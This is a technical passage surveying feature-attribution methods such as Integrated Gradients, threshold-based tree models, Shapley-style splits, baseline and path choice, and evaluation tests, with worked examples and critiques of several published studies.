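A tiny gap also doesn't show that the calculation used the intended baseline. Adding the test result to one of the artificial questions reduced the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To compare the two versions word by word, the program had to align the shorter text with the longer one and fill the remaining positions, which changed the model's output at the baseline. From this altered baseline, the test result appeared to raise the uncertainty by 0.0026. The attributions added up to 0.0027, so the gap was almost zero, but they explained this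 small increase instead of the original reduction of 0.479.

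## Models with thresholds, where the gradient fails

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of questions, such as whether an applicant's income is at least 40,000, and returns the same number for all inputs with the same answers. Lenders often use ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees. As a feature changes, the output stays constant until the feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. The gradient is zero wherever the output is constant, so a gradient sum misses the jumps however fine the grid. A fine enough grid does give accurate attributions for a ReLU network, because its output has corners but is continuous.

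### A single step

Consider the function

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 2x_1+x_2 \ge 1.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. On the straight-line path $2x_1+x_2$ equals $3t$, so the output jumps from 0 to 1 at $t=1/2$. Both partial derivatives are zero at every other point, and a gradient sum gives the attributions $(0,0)$ with ten points or with a million. (At $t=1/2$ the derivatives do not exist, but software that computes gradients automatically usually returns zero there as well.) The integral of the derivatives is also zero, so the sum has no quadrature error and the attributions are still wrong. The proof of completeness breaks down in its last line, because the fundamental theorem of calculus does not hold for a function that jumps.

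The completeness gap shows the problem, because it is 1, the whole change in output, at every grid resolution. In a model that combines trees with smooth parts, the gap shrinks at first as the grid gets finer, then levels off above zero unless the jumps cancel.

One remedy is to smooth the step by replacing $f$ with the sigmoid $\sigma(\beta(2x_1+x_2-1.5))$. Its slope in $x_1$ is twice its slope in $x_2$ everywhere, so the attributions are in the ratio 2 to 1 for every sharpness $\beta$. They tend to $(2/3, 1/3)$ as $\beta$ grows, and at $\beta=10$ they are within a millionth of these values.

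Smoothing corrects the integral, but the Riemann sum can still be far off because the integrand is a spike that becomes taller and narrower as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta=100$ and ten intervals, the midpoint rule misses the spike and gives feature 1 a share of about 0.00001, while the right-endpoint rule has a grid point exactly on the spike and gives 5. With 200 midpoints the share is 0.6666. The number of points needed grows in proportion to $\beta$ for a smoothed step, but stays bounded for a smoothed ReLU as the bend sharpens.

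The limiting attributions also depend on which sequence of smooth approximations to the step we use, as Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*. For example, if we replace the slanted boundary with a tiny vertical piece where the path crosses it, and smooth the result very sharply, feature 1 gets all the credit, however small the piece is. The split of 2/3 and 1/3 comes from approximations that are constant along lines parallel to the boundary, which seem the natural choice here.

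The micro-player game, in which every small step of a feature is a player, needs no derivatives. At $m=1$ it gives $(1,0)$, because feature 1 alone raises $2x_1+x_2$ to 2 and feature 2 alone raises it only to 1. At $m=2$ each feature has two steps, and the four steps can arrive in six patterns. In four of these, a step of feature 1 carries the sum past 1.5, so the shares are $(2/3,1/3)$. The shares are $(0.7,0.3)$ at $m=3$ and $(0.674,0.326)$ at $m=10$. A step of feature 1 raises the sum twice as much as a step of feature 2, so in a long random order it is twice as likely to cross the threshold. The shares therefore converge to the same limit as with smoothing, and they do so quite quickly.

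### Two thresholds close together

Convergence is much slower for a function that a small tree can compute:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0.5 \text{ and } x_2 \ge 0.6,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the output doesn't change when $x_1$ reaches 0.5, because $x_2$ is still below its threshold. The output jumps when $x_2$ reaches 0.6, so all the credit should go to feature 2 as the grid gets finer.

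In the micro-player game, feature 1 reaches its threshold after $a=\lceil 0.5m\rceil$ steps and feature 2 after $b=\lceil 0.6m\rceil$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Whichever feature gets there last earns the whole credit. Among the first $a+b-1$ steps in a random order, either at least $a$ belong to feature 1 or at least $b$ belong to feature 2, but never both. Feature 1 is last in the second case, so its share is

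$$S_1 = \sum_{j\ge b} \frac{\binom mj\binom m{a+b-1-j}}{\binom{2m}{a+b-1}} .$$

For $m=10$ this is $60{,}626/184{,}756$, or 0.328.

| Steps per feature $m$ | Share of feature 1 (limit 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.310 |
| 10 | 0.328 |
| 11 | 0.335 |
| 12 | 0.207 |
| 15 | 0.358 |
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.078 |
| 270 | 0.010 |

The share moves up and down because of the rounding. With five steps, both features need three steps to reach their thresholds, even though the thresholds differ, so the credit splits equally. Going from 11 to 12 steps leaves the number feature 1 needs at six but raises the number feature 2 needs from seven to eight, which makes feature 2 more likely to reach its threshold last.

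Feature 1's share is still 0.078 at $m=100$ because of the random order of the steps, not because of rounding. If each step arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, feature 1 reaches its threshold at about time 0.5 and feature 2 at about time 0.6. Each of these times has a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt m$, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about $0.7/\sqrt m$. At $m=10$ that is 0.22, more than twice the distance of 0.1 between the thresholds, so feature 1 often finishes last by chance. The number of steps needed to bring feature 1's share down to a given level grows with the inverse square of the distance between the thresholds. Reaching 1% takes about 270 steps per feature here, but would take about 27,000 if the thresholds were 0.5 and 0.51.

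The limit itself is unstable under small changes to the thresholds. If feature 2's threshold moves from 0.501 to 0.499, feature 1 becomes the last to cross and the attributions flip from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, although the two models differ only on inputs where feature 2 is between 0.499 and 0.501. When both thresholds are exactly 0.5, each feature gets half at every $m$. The random-order Shapley value is $(1/2,1/2)$ in all these cases, since it uses only the outputs at the corners. Retraining a tree on slightly different data can easily move a threshold by this much, so the straight-line attribution for a single tree may depend more on the training sample than on the features.

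Averaging over many baselines, which Ward and colleagues describe as the usual practice, makes the attributions change less abruptly when a threshold shifts. From the baseline $(0,0)$, all the credit goes to feature 2. From $(0,0.5)$, $x_2$ reaches 0.6 a fifth of the way along the path, and all the credit goes to feature 1. When the baselines are spread out, a small shift in a threshold changes the order of crossing for only a few of them.

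### The recommended resolutions

Belahcen and Mussard recommend the following numbers of steps per feature, based on what gave stable attributions in their experiments:

| Model | Typical $m$ | Suggested starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear models, such as logistic regression | 4–6 | 5 |
| Multilayer perceptrons | 6–10 | 8 |
| Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost | 8–15 | 10 |

They explain that a tree model's shares may change when a finer grid separates thresholds that a coarser one had merged. But in the two-threshold example, feature 1's share lies between 0.21 and 0.36 for every $m$ from 8 to 15, although its limit is zero. Their stopping rule would not stop in that range. By a normal approximation, it would stop near $m=120$, when feature 1 still gets about 6% of the credit.

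The example is a harder case than most real ensembles, whose output is a sum over many trees with many small jumps. Errors from different pairs of thresholds may partly cancel, which could explain why the stopping rule ended at 15 steps or fewer in all their tests. But their limit theorem does not cover trees, and they describe the integral for trees as a smooth approximation. The shares can also depend heavily on $m$.

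This matters for one of Belahcen and Mussard's main examples, an XGBoost model of heart disease. They compare a healthy patient with a sick one whose cholesterol is higher (258 instead of 240), whose maximum heart rate is lower, and whose electrocardiogram changes more during exercise. The interaction of the three features adds 0.0103 to the model's score. An equal split gives cholesterol a share of 0.0034, while the micro-player game gives it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive share a sign error that could misdirect treatment. But the negative share depends on which cholesterol thresholds lie between 240 and 258, and on when the path crosses them relative to the other features' thresholds. A much finer grid would be a useful check. With 100 steps for each of the three features, it would take about a million runs of the model, which is feasible for trees. Both signs describe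 only the model, so neither is evidence about what cholesterol does to a patient.

### Giving credit at the jumps

For trees, one can calculate the limit without a grid. Generalized Integrated Gradients, which Merrill and colleagues developed to explain credit decisions, integrates the gradient between jumps and adds each jump to the attribution of the feature that caused it. The method finds every position on the path where a feature crosses a threshold. If only one feature crosses at a position, it receives the whole change in output there. In the two-threshold example, the crossing at $t=0.5$ changes nothing and the crossing at $t=0.6$ gives 1 to feature 2, so the attributions are $(0,1)$.

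The method also handles models that are partly smooth. Suppose the output is $x_1$ when $x_2$ is below 0.6, and $2x_1$ otherwise. On the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the slope in $x_1$ is 1 for the first 60% of the path and 2 for the rest, so feature 1 gets an attribution of $0.6+0.8=1.4$. When $x_2$ reaches the threshold, $x_1$ is 0.6, so the output jumps by 0.6, which the method attributes to feature 2. The attributions add up to 2, the total change in output. A gradient sum would include the 1.4 but omit the 0.6 from the jump.

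When several features cross their thresholds at the same position, an attribution method has to divide the jump among them. If $k$ features do so, they create $2^k$ small regions around the crossing point, one for each combination of features that are past their thresholds. Merrill and colleagues treat the outputs in these regions as a cooperative game and use its Shapley values. If both thresholds in the example are 0.5, the four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and each feature gets half of the jump. The micro-player game has the same limit when every feature has the same number of steps, because the features are equally likely to cross in any order.

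They prove that no other method satisfies their axioms for models whose jumps all lie at thresholds of single features. Besides completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry, they require that reversing the path changes only the signs of the attributions, and that the attributions depend only on the model's outputs close to the path. The last condition excludes the random-order Shapley value, which uses outputs at distant corners, so the theorem gives no reason to reject that method to someone who thinks those corners are relevant. For the smooth stretches, the proof relies on the uniqueness of Integrated Gradients, but Lerma and Lucas showed that the symmetry argument for that uniqueness was faulty. Their counterexamples use paths away from the straight line, which the last condition rules out, so the proof can probably be repaired.

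The proof does not cover slanted boundaries. For these, Merrill and colleagues suggest dividing the jump in proportion to the components of a vector perpendicular to the boundary, which gives $(2/3,1/3)$ for the step at $2x_1+x_2=1.5$. If the features change by different amounts, each component should also be multiplied by its feature's change, because otherwise the shares would depend on the units.

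A tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of horizontal and vertical pieces. The path normally crosses the staircase on one piece, so a single tree gives $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ no matter how small the steps are. In an ensemble whose staircases lie at random positions, about two thirds of the trees credit feature 1, because the vertical pieces are twice as long in total as the horizontal ones. Ensembles can therefore have more reasonable attributions than their individual trees.

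Ward and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the crossings. It starts at the top of the tree with the whole path. At each node, if both ends of the current segment fall on the same side of the threshold, it follows the branch for that side. Otherwise, it cuts the segment at the threshold and sends each part down its own branch. The result is an ordered list of crossings, with the feature responsible for each and the output between them. In the worst case the algorithm visits every leaf, but it needs no choice of $m$. The printed pseudocode needs correcting before use, because it swaps the start and end of the path when interpolating and sends both parts of a cut segment down the same branch.

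For a plain sum of trees, linearity lets the program treat each tree separately. But lenders often convert the score into a rank, because they want to approve a fixed percentage of applicants. The change in rank at a crossing depends on the total score at that point, so the program must first merge the lists of crossings from all the trees. If a crossing raises an applicant from the 40th to the 70th percentile, the feature that caused it gets 30 points.

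Merrill and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial classification task with a third feature added. When that feature was noise, it received almost no credit, and when it equalled the correct answer, it received all the credit. This is a reasonable check that credit goes to the features the model uses, but many other attribution methods would also pass, so passing it is not evidence for this way of dividing the jumps over others.

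### Categories and inputs without a halfway point

Following the straight line through a tree has a weakness when features are yes-or-no. If such a feature is coded as 0 or 1, any threshold between them separates the two values equally well. When all the thresholds are 0.5, the path crosses them together and Generalized Integrated Gradients returns the random-order Shapley value. Ward and colleagues regard this as a special strength of the method, although their published algorithm leaves out simultaneous crossings. But if one threshold is 0.5 and another is 0.6, the two-threshold example applies and feature 2 receives the entire attribution. The two models still give the same predictions for every applicant in real data, because neither feature ever takes a value between 0 and 1.

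Belahcen and Mussard avoid these fictitious values with their mixture, a weighted average of the outputs at the two categories. When a feature has covered a fraction $t$ of its change, the mixture is the expected output if the feature has switched with probability $t$. The model receives only categories that exist, and where a threshold lies between their codes has no effect. In the two-threshold example with two yes-or-no features, each feature gets half, which seems right for two conditions that must both hold.

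The mixture splits the interaction between two categorical features equally, which is hard to reconcile with Belahcen and Mussard's own credit example. A loan applicant has no checking account and a poor credit history, and both change in the successful application. The interaction between the two is worth 0.132, so an equal split would give each feature 0.066, but Belahcen and Mussard report 0.114 for the checking account and 0.018 for the credit history. The program must therefore have moved at least one of them through intermediate values as if it were a number. The difference of 0.048 from an equal split, or 7.4% of the total improvement in the score, then depends partly on how the model treats codes between those of the two applications. This is legitimate only if the intermediate codes mean something, as they would for a credit history graded on a scale but not for whether an applicant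 has a checking account.

In banks' stress tests, even the data can lack a meaningful midpoint. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* considers two forecasts of loan losses made from portfolios a year apart. During that year some borrowers repaid or defaulted and others took out new loans, so the two files contain different loans. If a row describes one borrower in the first file and another in the second, the midpoint averages their credit ratings and collateral values, which describes a loan that nobody took out. The model would still return a number for that loan, and the Riemann sum would include the model's gradient there.

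The same paper notes that risk models often sort continuous quantities, such as balances and economic indicators, into buckets. Suppose a model predicts a loss of 1% on mortgages below 80% of the house's value and 3% on those above. When falling house prices push a mortgage from 75% to 85%, the predicted loss triples, but a gradient sum attributes none of the increase to house prices. Attributing the jump at 80% to house prices solves the problem here because the midpoint makes sense, but a similar fix would not work for the mismatched loans, whose path is meaningless.

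For such changes, the paper recommends switching whole inputs from the old run to the new one and computing Shapley values, possibly alongside gradients for the continuous inputs. With five groups of inputs (the loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models, the business assumptions and the managers' adjustments), this takes 30 runs beyond the two the bank already has. Some combinations may still be impossible, because a new model may need data fields that the old portfolio file lacks, or the managers may have approved an adjustment only for a particular scenario. The paper treats inputs that cannot change separately as a single player. The bank then learns the combined effect of the new model and the new data, but not how much each contributed.

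## Whether a more accurate integral gives a better explanation

A Riemann sum can be very close to the integral without answering the user's question, because adding grid points does not change whether the integral itself answers it. A doctor, for example, may want to know which symptoms a model relied on, and a rejected applicant may want to know what to change to get the loan.

### Adding and removing features in order

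Researchers usually test how useful attributions are by editing the input. An insertion test starts from an uninformative input, such as a blank image, and adds the real feature values in order of attribution, highest first. The score is the area under the curve of the model's output, which is large if the output rises early. A deletion test removes features in the same order, and a small area is better.

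Both tests use only the order of the features, so a crude Riemann sum that ranks them the same way as the exact integral gets the same score.

An inaccurate sum can even beat the exact integral. Take $f = x_1x_2^2 + 0.2x_1$ on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1.2:

| Attribution | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output after inserting the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.533 | 0.667 | 0 |
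| Left sum with one point | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Random-order Shapley value | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The left sum misses five-sixths of the change in output, but it ranks $x_1$ first and gets the better insertion score. It also does better on the deletion test, because removing $x_1$ first brings the output to 0, while removing $x_2$ first leaves it at 0.2. The random-order Shapley value does well here because it is calculated from the same mixtures of baseline and input values that an insertion test runs the model on. The straight-line path does not pass through these mixtures.

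This matters for the results of *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, where better-placed grid points raised insertion scores on ImageNet by up to 20%. Swain and Singhi note that the score measures how useful an attribution map is and was not designed to measure how close a sum is to the integral. They assume that exact attributions would generally score higher, because errors in the sum add noise to the map. This is plausible for photographs, where scattered errors can push background pixels up the ranking. But it assumes that accuracy improves explanations, so the scores are only indirect evidence that it does. A direct test would compare the scores of exact attributions with those of increasingly fine sums, for example on the CIFAR-10 networks for which Sotoudeh and Thakur computed the integral exactly. The experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closest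 to this. Exact integration had almost the same fidelity as a 50-point sum on the same polynomial networks.

Cui and Fan reject removal tests altogether, because removing one element destroys its relationships with the others. They give the example of a couple with a child. There would be no child without the man, so a removal test credits the child entirely to him, but the same test would also credit the child entirely to the woman. They also reject comparing attributions with the image regions that people consider important, because a mismatch may come from the model rather than the attribution method.

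Cui and Fan would judge attributions by the completeness gap alone, but the gap is also zero for the random-order Shapley value, whether or not that value is useful. Their own experiments show a similar limit. Attributing a network's output to the features in different layers gave visibly different maps, which they regard as equally valid. The gap was also not always small. They explained the class probabilities of DETR, an object detector, on 1,194 images with 256 steps and repeated the worst cases with 2,000. The error was 0.03 for features from a late layer but 0.27 for features from an earlier one.

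### A digit, a loan and a heart patient

Belahcen and Mussard run a form of insertion test on handwritten digits, using a network that classifies 99.7% of test images correctly. They take one image of a 1 and one of a 7 that differ noticeably in 109 pixels. In order of attribution, they change these pixels from their values in the 1 to their values in the 7, and record the network's probability for 7.

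| Order of the pixels | Edits to reach 0.5 | Edits to reach 0.9 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-player game, $m=10$ | 4 | 6 | 0.8928 |
| Equal splitting | 5 | 6 | 0.8916 |
| Size of the change in the pixel | 14 | 21 | 0.5823 |
| Random, average of 200 trials | – | – | 0.1094 |

Equal splitting is the random-order Shapley value. Both attributions do far better than ordering pixels by how much they change, which doesn't use the model. This is good evidence that the attributions identify pixels the network responds to, at least for this pair of images.

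The two attributions differ by only 0.0012, which gives almost no reason to prefer one value over the other. If the area is the average probability over the 109 edits, the differences add up to about 0.13, and a single edit could account for all of it. Both attributions are also estimates from random orders of the players, so another run might reverse the result. Belahcen and Mussard acknowledge that the difference is small and comes from one transition.

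The credit study covers 138 applicants with low scores and pairs each one's application with an altered version that succeeds. The two versions differ in 2.5 features on average. The micro-player game and equal splitting rank the features differently in 17 of the 138 cases, or 12.3%.

One applicant's score rises by 0.657 when four features change:

| Feature | Equal splitting | Micro-player game, $m=5$ |
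|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.333 | 0.439 |
| Credit history | 0.177 | 0.093 |
| Loans elsewhere | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Housing | 0.017 | 0.012 |

Both methods rank the checking account first but disagree about second place. The share of such disagreements measures only how often the methods differ, though Belahcen and Mussard call it a measure of faithfulness. Nobody knows the right order in these cases, so the 17 disagreements could be improvements, mistakes or some of each.

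The heart-disease study has the same problem. Equal splitting gives cholesterol a positive share of the three-way interaction, while the micro-player game gives it a negative share and assigns 0.0069 to maximum heart rate and 0.0077 to the change in the electrocardiogram. The positive share carries no information about cholesterol, because equal splitting gives each of the three features a third of the interaction regardless of how the model uses them. Every share of a positive interaction is therefore positive.

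The change of sign does not necessarily affect cholesterol's total attribution either, because that total also includes cholesterol's separate effect and its shares of the interactions with each of the other two features, which could easily outweigh the negative share. Belahcen and Mussard add that lowering cholesterol again would suppress the interaction that pushes the prediction towards disease. A negative share suggests the opposite, since it means that the rise in cholesterol weakened this interaction. A clinician who accepted their interpretation would draw the wrong conclusion about the model even if the share were calculated exactly.

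Neither study has an independent ground truth, which would settle such disputes. The test on a synthetic function does not provide one either, because it uses the integral as the standard.

### How far the baseline and the path move the numbers

A change of baseline can easily matter more than the quadrature error. For $x_1x_2^2$ at the input $(1,1)$, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(0, 0.5)$ leaves the rise in output at 1 but changes the exact share of $x_1$ from 1/3 to 0.583 and that of $x_2$ from 2/3 to 0.417, which reverses their ranking. The share of $x_1$ changes by 0.25, while its quadrature error with 50 grid points and the first baseline is 0.010 for the right-endpoint rule and 0.00003 for the midpoint rule. Both baselines have an output of zero, so both satisfy the advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero.

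Cui and Fan allow any baseline that suits the user's purpose, but all their experiments use an input of zeros as the baseline. The experiments therefore do not show how much the choice of baseline matters on a trained network.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* provides such measurements for both baseline and path. The study uses a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants, with data from 217 people. A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the model converts each count into a learned list of numbers, called an embedding. It has no embedding for half a copy, so the path has to run through the space of embeddings, where a straight line passes through combinations that no person has. As an alternative, the researchers use a cohort path, which goes from a healthy person to the patient through the genotypes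 of other people in the training data, in about four straight segments.

With 50 steps, the completeness gap was 0.011 for the straight line and 0.008 for the cohort path. Yet the two rankings of the variants had a correlation of only 0.41, and their top 100 lists shared 38 variants, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Part of the disagreement may arise because the cohort method normally averages over several baselines.

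The gaps do not rule out larger errors in single variants, so we cannot compare path and quadrature error exactly. *XU-RS* gives a rough comparison from a different model. Its quadrature error left a completeness gap of 0.64 but barely changed the ranking, whereas changing the path in the genotype model changed most of the ranking.

The straight line gives different results partly because the model behaves erratically between observed genotypes, where no training data constrain it. The gradient was on average 2.5 times as large on the straight line as on the cohort path, and its variance from step to step was almost ten times as large. The path can matter only if the model uses interactions between features. To check whether it does, the researchers trained a version in which each variant has a separate, additive effect. Its area under the ROC curve for telling patients from controls was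 0.681, compared with 0.732 for the full model. The difference is modest but supports the claim that the full model uses interactions.

Across straight-line attributions from five different healthy people, the ranks of the top 100 variants had a standard deviation of about 260 places (a variance of 68,400). Random ranks among 1,654 variants would have a standard deviation of about 480. Averaging over many baselines reduced the standard deviation from about 260 to about 150, and the cohort path reduced it to about 120.

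Some of this change in the attributions is correct. A patient and a healthy person differ on average at 612 variants, and the other 1,042 get zero because they are the same in both people. Comparing the patient with a different healthy person changes which variants get zero. Each set of attributions may be correct for its own comparison, but a user who wants to know which variants matter in general should not rely on any one of them.

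Preparing a baseline can also unintentionally change the difference to be explained, as the word-by-word alignment in *XU-RS* did. Across the four artificial medical questions, the change ranged from 0.20 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the smallest change was about 18,000 times the largest completeness gap.

### Tests with a known answer

The genotype study includes two removal tests with opposite biases. The first sets the top-ranked variants to their reference values one by one, which favours methods that score variants independently. The second replaces each edited genotype with the nearest one in the data, which favours the cohort path. The researchers treat the first test as the main result because it is biased against their method.

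They also built a test with known causes. They combined real human DNA sequences into artificial people, chose 30 causal variants, and used a rule with interactions between these variants to determine who had the disease. They trained the model on these people and checked whether the attributions ranked the 30 variants highly. The recovery score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.02 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

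| Method | Completeness gap | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Recovery, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Straight-line integral | 0.011 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Changing one variant at a time | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Shapley estimate with observed genotypes | – | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Cohort path | 0.008 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

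The deletion and insertion areas come from the first removal test. In the second test, the deletion area was 0.35 for the cohort path and 0.47 for the straight line.

The method in the third row changes each variant separately and records how the output changes. The sum of its contributions misses the total by 0.29, about 26 times the straight line's gap, but it does better than the straight line on all three tests. A small gap therefore does not indicate that an attribution will find the variants that matter.

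When the disease rule had no interactions, the straight line and the cohort path recovered the variants about equally well, with scores of 0.61 and 0.62. The theory predicts this for an additive model, and the result makes it less likely that the test is just biased towards the cohort path.

The scores depended heavily on the amount of training data. With 200 artificial people, close to the size of the real study, the straight line scored 0.11 and the cohort path 0.19. The researchers therefore treat their rankings for real patients as weak evidence about individual variants. A low score may be due to the model rather than the attribution method, because a model trained on 200 people may not have learned to use the causal variants, and adding grid points would not fix that.

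*XU-RS* reports the same difficulty with text. In one artificial question, the decisive test result takes up eight tokens (words or parts of words). When the baselines were prompts from the training data, these tokens received 2% of the total attribution magnitude, less than an average stretch of eight tokens. With the paired question as the baseline, they received 53%, although both calculations had passed the numerical checks.

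The second, paired baseline gives zero to every token that is the same in both versions, so few other tokens could outrank the test result. The order of the answer options in the artificial questions also gave the model a shortcut, so it may not have needed the test result. The comparison therefore does not establish that the second baseline found the evidence and the first missed it. The researchers knew where they had put the evidence but not whether the model used it, and they do not claim that the attributions recover it.

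On real examination questions, replacing the embedding of the highest-ranked token with zeros changed the model's uncertainty by 0.038 more than doing the same to random tokens in SmolLM3-3B, and by 0.045 more in Llama-2-7B. Each result is an average over 100 questions, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The attributions came from random sampling, which had failed the completeness check on the artificial questions. They still identified influential tokens, though those tokens are not necessarily medically relevant.

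The quantity being explained may also be a poor choice. The uncertainty measure in *XU-RS* was worse at identifying wrong answers than a low probability of the chosen answer. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.634 compared with 0.680 for SmolLM3-3B, and 0.598 compared with 0.671 for Llama-2-7B. An exact attribution would explain this measure perfectly but would not make it better at identifying wrong answers.

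### The impossibility theorem

Theory also gives a reason why accuracy may not help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that any complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing when someone uses it to infer how a model behaves. The result covers both the integral and the random-order Shapley value. It assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy. It applies to tasks such as describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding features that the model should not rely on, and advising people how to get a better decision.

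An example with one feature shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare the models

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = x - \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{\pi}.$$

Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But the slope at the input is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so an applicant who raises $x$ slightly above 1 gets a better score from $f$ and a worse one from $g$. If the two models are equally likely, using the attribution to predict which will happen is no better than guessing.

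The same problem arises with many features. We can add to any model a function of feature $i$ alone that is zero at both the baseline and the input. Every attribution stays the same by linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom, but the added function can give the model any slope in $x_i$ at the input.

In this example, a finer grid makes the answer worse. The right-endpoint sum with one point is the slope at the input times the change, so it gives 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$ and predicts the direction correctly. With two points, the sum is exact but equals 1 for both models, so it no longer distinguishes their directions.

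The theorem shows that a complete and linear method can fail, but such a method may still work on some networks and tasks, because training does not produce arbitrary functions. On the genotype model, the straight-line integral did clearly better than a random ranking in every test. This evidence comes from experiments with particular models. The axioms alone do not guarantee such a result, however accurately one computes the integral.

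Another reply is that the integral is meant to divide the change in output between two given inputs among the features, not to predict the effect of a further small change. This is also true, and the integral divides the change correctly for $f$ and $g$. But anyone who gives this reply accepts the practical point that Bilodeau and colleagues draw from their theorem. They advise users to define the task first, and argue that running the model repeatedly can then work better than a complex attribution method.

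For the applicant in the example, two runs of the model are enough, one at $x=1$ and one slightly above it. The loan applicant with four possible changes could run the model on all 16 combinations and see which change helps most on its own and which ones work only together. The micro-player game requires those 16 scores anyway. With many features, one cannot try every combination, but simple tests may still be worth the extra computation. In the genotype study, changing one variant at a time found more of the planted variants than the straight line did, though it takes up to 1,654 runs of the model per person, compared with 50 gradient evaluations.
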